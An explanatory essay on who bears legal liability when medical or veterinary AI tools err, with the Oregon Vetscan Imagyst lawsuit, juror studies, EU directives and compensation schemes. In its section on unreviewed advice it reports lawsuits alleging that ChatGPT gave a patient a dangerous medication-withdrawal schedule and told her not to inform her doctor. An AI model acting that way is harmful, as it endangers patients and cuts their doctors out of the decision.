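A doctor's liability depends on whether she gave standard care, not on whether the AI was right. A doctor who rejects a better but unusual dose is therefore not liable, even though her patient is worse off. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues warned that the threat of liability could keep patients from benefiting when AI outperforms doctors. They thought the standard of care might shift as AI became part of ordinary practice. In a passage quoted by HealthExec, they predicted that doctors would be able to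 cite their reliance on AI as a defence well before courts held them liable for rejecting its advice.

That shift is incomplete. Sánchez describes a transitional period in which using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. But NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims citing AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. The regulator of British doctors has also received referrals about misuse of AI.

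The table is little help when evidence is thin, because there may be no standard care to compare with. If an owner sues a veterinarian over a handbook dose she gave a tortoise, neither of them can cite an established dose. A court would have to look at how she decided: whether she checked a reputable source, told the owner that the dose was a guess and arranged to see the tortoise again.

### The practitioner follows wrong advice

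Suppose software scores a lump in a patient's lung as probably harmless, and it turns out to be cancer. Doctors can't tell for certain from a scan alone whether such a lump is malignant, so the doctor could not have checked the score by looking harder. Her liability would probably depend on whether a careful doctor would have relied on the score, considering whether the developer's data included patients like this one and whether anything in the patient's history suggested cancer. If her reliance was reasonable, she was not negligent, even though the score was wrong. By contrast, a software recommendation would not protect a doctor who prescribed penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy to it.

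If a clinician was negligent, her hospital would have to pay, and some hospitals may face a claim even if nobody was negligent. An Oregon appeals court applied the state's strict product liability law to a hospital over an anti-nausea drug that a woman blamed for her child's heart defects, according to the AMA's *Judicial Advocacy*. The AMA fears that the ruling could also make hospitals and doctors liable for defective devices. To extend it to software, a court would have to go further and find that a hospital supplies software to a patient when it runs the patient's scan through it.

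The maker will probably argue that the doctor made the decision. That argument is weaker if the doctor could not check the output, and stronger if the report contained a warning. The outcome of a dispute in Oregon may depend on such a warning.

### The lawsuit over Imagyst

In October 2025, an 11-year-old Belgian Tervuren sheepdog came to Columbia Veterinary Hospital in The Dalles, Oregon, with a fast-growing lump on its neck. The staff took a sample of cells and ran it through Vetscan Imagyst, an AI system from the animal health company Zoetis that analyses cells and returns a report. The hospital sued Zoetis on 30 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1631* (2026). In *The Algorithm in the Exam Room*, Cuevas gives the fullest account of the hospital's allegations, which no court had tested when she wrote.

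The report allegedly noted features of mast cells and spindle cells, which both occur in common cancers, but classified the lump as inflammation. The surgeons therefore removed it with the narrow margin of surrounding tissue suitable for a benign lump. A biopsy at Oregon State University then found an aggressive cancer that the operation had not fully removed. The dog had a second operation and died of complications.

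The hospital also alleges that Zoetis altered the original AI report after staff pointed out the discrepancy. Company representatives allegedly apologised later on a call, acknowledged the error and admitted that other customers had seen similar misclassifications. Zoetis had not publicly responded to these claims in detail when Cuevas wrote.

Cuevas, a veterinarian herself, thinks there is a strong argument that the hospital should have double-checked, particularly with those types of cells. Zoetis could make the same argument, since it offers a pathologist's review for an extra fee. In the month the hospital sued, a Zoetis manager told Vet Times that AI is "a tool" whose output veterinarians can check themselves or send to a pathologist (Vet Times' *Zoetis aims to combine best of both worlds following VPG acquisition* (2026)). The hospital could reply that it paid for a classification,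 and that the classification contradicted the findings beside it. Zoetis' leaflet, *Vetscan Imagyst AI Masses* (2025), promises accurate results in minutes and "expert-level" AI, and supports those claims with references to internal studies listed as "data on file".

The software may also have lacked a category for the dog's cancer. Clinician's Brief's *Peg's Case* says the Imagyst program for lumps can identify three kinds of tumour, fatty tissue, cysts and inflammation in skin. Mast cell tumour is one of the three, but soft tissue sarcomas, the cancers usually associated with spindle cells, are not. If the dog had a sarcoma, the program would have been in the same position as the obstruction software with a rabbit, and the sample should have gone to a pathologist. Neither account of the lawsuit names the cancer, so this is only a possibility.

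To recover anything for the death, the hospital would also have to show that a correct report would have changed the outcome. Removing a cancer from a dog's neck with wide margins is a bigger operation, and an old dog might have died from it as well.

The suit accuses Zoetis of fraud and deceptive trade practices. Cuevas thinks it relies on Oregon's consumer protection statute largely because no device rules cover veterinary AI. That can be only part of the reason, because negligence and product liability claims don't require a regulator to have reviewed the product. In a separate Oregon complaint from June, Hazel's House Animal Rescue (2026) brought both of those claims, and one for unlawful trade practices, against Revival Animal Health.

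The kind of loss probably matters more. The dog belonged to a family, and the hospital's own losses are mainly financial. American product liability law generally leaves such losses to claims for breach of contract or fraud. Consumer law also suits the allegation that Zoetis misled customers about how often such errors occur. But Oregon's statute mainly covers goods and services of the sort people buy for personal, family or household use, and Zoetis may argue that a system for veterinary hospitals is not that sort of product.

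Zoetis has defeated consumer claims before. In October 2025 a federal court in New Jersey dismissed a suit by eight pet owners over the safety of its arthritis drug Librela. The court found that they had not adequately pleaded consumer fraud or breach of warranty, according to dvm360's *Judge drops class action lawsuit against Zoetis over Librela* (2025). The Oregon hospital's allegations are more specific, and some concern a particular report and a particular phone call.

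Other clinics have sued their suppliers. *IDEXX Software Defect Blamed For At Least 40 Dog Deaths* (Varona, 2026) covers a suit by two Los Angeles clinics against the diagnostics company IDEXX. The clinics allege that IDEXX concealed a fault in an algorithm, and that false test results led to at least 40 dog deaths. Owners usually complain to the clinic first, so a clinic has good reason to try to pass the cost on to the supplier.

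### The practitioner overrides right advice

Suppose software flags a possible lung cancer on a scan. The radiologist takes it for an old scar and dismisses the flag, and a year later the patient has advanced cancer. The software's maker is unlikely to be liable because its product worked. The radiologist was negligent if a careful colleague would have ordered another scan, and her hospital would then have to pay. The patient might also blame the hospital directly if it installed a tool with so many false alarms that its radiologists stopped reading them.

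In an American trial, the jury usually decides whether the radiologist was careful enough. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors might react by giving 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI recommendation and the patient is harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants and added German adults and German physicians. Physicians' views matter in Germany because judges there rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

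Each participant read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

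| AI's recommendation and the doctor's response | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

In all three groups, a doctor who rejected standard advice seemed less reasonable than one who accepted it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference to how reasonable the doctor seemed. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily stand in the way of medical AI.

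US adults rated a doctor's choice of dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. They rated the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had advised against it. They rated the unusual dose 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it, the same difference of 0.42 points. Among German physicians, the AI's support raised the rating of the unusual dose by 0.76 points, enough to make it look as reasonable as the standard one. Price and colleagues had expected that following unusual advice would expose a doctor to liability.

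The experiment has limits. Every average rating was above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to accept even the worst-rated decision as one that a careful doctor could make. The researchers excluded 43% of participants, for reasons such as failing attention checks. Everyone judged one cancer case on their own, whereas jurors hear experts and argue with each other. The sample included only 248 German physicians, so the finding that accepting and rejecting unusual advice are equivalent is shaky for that group. Their results are compatible with a preference of up to 0.67 points for accepting it, nearly as large as the preference for accepting standard advice.

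In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed version, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and 73% did when the AI had found the bleed she missed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result without AI.

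Participants in the brain-bleed version were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. At the invented general practice, 196 of the software's 214 flags are wrong. A veterinarian who dismisses those 196 and one accurate flag has made one error in 197 dismissals. A court would hear only about the error, so her lawyer should bring up the 196 correct dismissals.

### The practitioner decides badly after the tool defers

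If the software displays "the model defers to you" and the doctor then misses a patient's heart failure, the doctor's legal position is much the same as it would be without the software. A court would ask what a careful doctor would have done for that patient. The doctor's employer would be liable for her negligence, and perhaps for its own if it had cut specialist cover because it assumed the software would handle the difficult cases.

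The maker seems safest from liability when the software defers, because its product gave no advice about heart failure. But a patient could argue that the deferral message is a design defect. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when the software deferred, compared with 31% when they had no software.

She would struggle to prove that the message harmed her. Of 42 patients who miss a treatment after a deferral, about 31 would have missed it anyway, so the message caused 11 of the missed treatments, or roughly a quarter. American and English courts normally ask whether the defect more likely than not caused the injury. If each of the 42 sued with only these figures, all would lose, including the 11 whom the message had harmed.

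The British mammogram test gives a different result. Readers missed 29% of the cancers in question when working alone and 61% when using software that had failed to mark them. By the same reasoning, the software accounts for 32 of every 61 misses, or 52%, which is just enough to win. These estimates are far too rough for a court to rely on the difference, but they show how an all-or-nothing test can clear a maker of all liability for harm its design did cause.

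### The tool should have deferred

A veterinarian might operate on a healthy rabbit because software trained on very few rabbits reported an obstruction with 96% confidence. If the instructions limited the product to dogs and cats, she would have trouble defending her decision. If the company never disclosed which species it had tested the software on, her best defence would be that she had asked the company for that information. A clinic that treats many rabbits would share the blame if it had bought the software without asking.

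The maker faces a greater risk of liability here than in the other cases, since it could easily have prevented the error. In many American states, a person who claims that a design was faulty must show that a reasonable alternative existed. An obvious one here is a program that asks for the species and rejects films of rabbits. It's much harder to describe an alternative when the patient is a dog whose film differs from the training films in a way nobody recorded. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, points out that the cause of an error is difficult to establish when nobody can see how the system reached its answer.

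The European Union has made these claims easier to bring. Under its 2024 Product Liability Directive, software, including AI, is a product. The 1985 directive left that unclear for software sold on its own. The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

Suppose a program trained on people half her age misses the hip fracture of the 84-year-old woman on dialysis. Under the new directive:

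- She has to prove that the program was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the company was careless.
- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for patients over 80. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once she has shown that they are likely. The company can try to rebut this.
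- If her doctor was careless too, the company still owes her full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the doctor or hospital.

Under the last rule, a company cannot pay the patient less by pointing to a doctor who was supposed to check its work. In some cases, it can still argue that nobody could have found the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Companies that make products for poorly studied patients might be tempted to use that defence, but it should not help this one, because testing the program on old people would have revealed the problem.

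The EU's Product Liability Directive covers defective products but not the careless use of products that work properly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for giving its radiologist ten seconds per scan must therefore rely on national negligence law, which varies by country.

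### No practitioner sees the case

In the last stage of Utah's agreement with Doctronic, most prescription renewals would go out before a physician reviewed them. If one of those renewals injures a patient, there is no individual decision by a doctor to examine. The patient could still claim that the company was negligent in how it tested, limited and monitored the software, or that the software was defective. A clinic that lets a program send its discharge instructions automatically could face a similar claim, because it chose the arrangement.

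A doctor who carefully reviewed 10% of a month's renewals did what the agreement required, and it would be unfair to blame her for a mistake among the other 90%. The people who decided that 10% was enough should have to defend that figure.

Lawsuits against OpenAI may show how American courts handle harm from advice that no practitioner reviewed. ChatGPT is a general chatbot that patients use directly, not a decision-support tool, but the legal questions overlap. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026 for negligence and strict product liability, among other claims. He alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly told him he was safe and suggested he recover in a recliner while he had symptoms of blood clots in his lungs, according to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*. He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence.

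Another suit concerns Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy who asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her seizure medicine. It allegedly drew up a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days, later sped it up and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February 2026. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical care" and that she had used an older version, since withdrawn, according to Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026). In the logs, the chatbot occasionally told her to talk to doctors. A court may have to decide how much weight to give these reminders if the same program also supplied the dosing schedule.

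### When the patient is an animal

The law treats an animal as property, so the owner can usually recover its market value and perhaps the vet's bills. An 11-year-old pet has almost no market value. In a Washington case listed in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Veterinarian Issues*, a veterinarian admitted that her negligence had killed a couple's dog. The court let the couple claim for the loss of the dog's use but not for the loss of its companionship, which is most owners' main loss.

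The sums people claim reflect this. An Oregon man who blamed raw pet food for his cat's death from bird flu sought just under $8,000 for veterinary bills and legal fees (Gizmodo's *Oregon Man Sues Pet Food Company for Allegedly Killing His Cats*). He too sued under the state's unlawful trade practices law. A Nashville breeder is seeking $500,000 after the deaths of two dogs and injuries to a third, which she estimates could have brought in $288,000 in breeding revenue (NewsChannel 5's *Nashville dog breeder sues accused unlicensed veterinarian for $500K*). A maker could therefore owe a great deal for a missed obstruction in a champion dog but almost nothing for the same error in a child's elderly pet.

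Low damages also keep most errors out of court. Suppose a fault in the obstruction software kills 300 dogs at different clinics, each owner could recover $1,500, and a lawsuit costs $20,000. No owner would sue alone, although their claims total $450,000. A class action could solve this, and rescue organisations brought one against IDEXX in January 2024. They claimed that an algorithm had merged the records of animals with similar names, causing misdiagnoses, outbreaks of disease and deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *Mixed pet records led to disease, deaths, lawsuit claims* (2024).

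The new European directive may help some owners. It covers software whether or not it counts as a medical device, and damage to property, which would probably include a pet. A pet owner could then bring a claim without proving carelessness, even though no regulator had reviewed the product. A farmer probably couldn't, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. A veterinary company couldn't either, since only individuals can claim.

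A licensing board can investigate a veterinarian over the death of an elderly cat and restrict her licence, whatever the cat's market value. In animal medicine, she may therefore face serious professional consequences for an error for which the software company pays nothing.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car built to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, though the operator may have had little control over what the system did.

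One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to work out what was wrong. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but because of the system's design, they had little practice flying by hand at that height and had to take over when the plane was hardest to fly. A medical tool that settles the easy cases and passes on the hardest few could put a doctor in the same position.

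Lawton and colleagues applied a similar idea to compensation, using the term "liability sinks" for clinicians who take the blame for AI. A doctor can suffer before any court is involved. *Radiologist burnout* reports that more than 52% of breast radiologists in one survey named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

A fair reply is that practitioners choose their tools. No law requires a veterinarian to buy software that detects obstructions. She buys it to save time or avoid a radiologist's fee, and since she benefits from using it, she should accept some responsibility when it fails. Excusing her completely would also give her less reason to check its results.

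That reply is convincing when the person blamed is the one who chose the tool. It fits a practice owner who ignored a vendor's stated limits, but not a junior doctor whose hospital made the software its default, as in Ella's case, or a veterinarian who asked for test results and found that no vendor would supply them. Even for the practice owner, choosing badly is a different failing from misreading a film. She should answer for choosing a tool with no published evidence, and the maker should answer for a defect she could not have found.

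### Ways to share the cost

Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021), writing in the *Milbank Quarterly*, discuss insurance, indemnities and no-fault systems as ways to balance liability for medical AI. These remedies differ in how quickly they pay the patient and whether they give anyone a reason to prevent future errors.

Shared liability divides the compensation among the people who could have prevented the harm. Suppose a maker could spend $60,000 to correct a fault that would otherwise harm 100 patients, each owed $2,000 in compensation. If the practitioners pay all $200,000, the maker saves money by leaving the fault alone, but if the maker has to pay a third, about $67,000, correcting the fault is cheaper. The practitioners would still pay enough to have a reason to check. But somebody has to work out the shares, and a patient may wait years while lawyers argue about them. The European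 rule deals with this by letting the patient collect everything from the maker, which can pursue the others for their shares later.

An indemnity is a promise by the maker to reimburse the clinic for claims over the tool's errors. A company willing to give one probably believes in its product, so a buyer learns something by asking for one. But the promise is worth only what the company can afford to pay. If it lapses whenever the practitioner failed to "independently review" the output, it excludes most of the cases in which she would need it. A full indemnity, however, leaves her with no financial reason to check the output.

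Insurance pays out even if the tool's maker has gone bankrupt, and an insurer can charge more for a tool with a poor record. But if a tool for exotic pets has been tested on only 12 rabbits, the insurer has too little data to calculate a price, so it may charge a high one, refuse cover or guess.

A no-fault fund pays the injured patient without asking who was to blame. New Zealand compensates injuries from medical treatment this way, and the United States taxes each vaccine dose to finance a fund for vaccine injuries. If software read a million scans a year and caused 40 serious injuries averaging $50,000, a charge of $2 per scan would cover the payments, before administrative costs. Such a fund would help the patients in the deferral example, who could not prove that the message had caused their particular injury. It would still need a rule for deciding which injuries the software might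 have caused. A flat charge would also be the same for every company, however careful, so the charge should rise with a tool's error rate.

All of these depend on knowing what happened. A useful record would include the software version, the image or data it received, exactly what appeared on the screen, and what the practitioner decided and why. Sokol, who wrote the September opinion article that Sánchez cites, recommends that clinicians be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a system's recommendation, beyond the fact that the system produced it, and that they write the reason down. One sentence can be enough, such as "I dismissed the flag because the same shadow appears on last year's film."

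Some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, and a lawyer can later use a correct flag against the radiologist who dismissed it. That is a reason to keep the flag and store the tool's false-alarm rate in the same file. The maker also should not hold the only copy of a report. If Zoetis did alter the Oregon report, a copy the hospital had saved on the day it arrived would show what the surgeons read before they operated.
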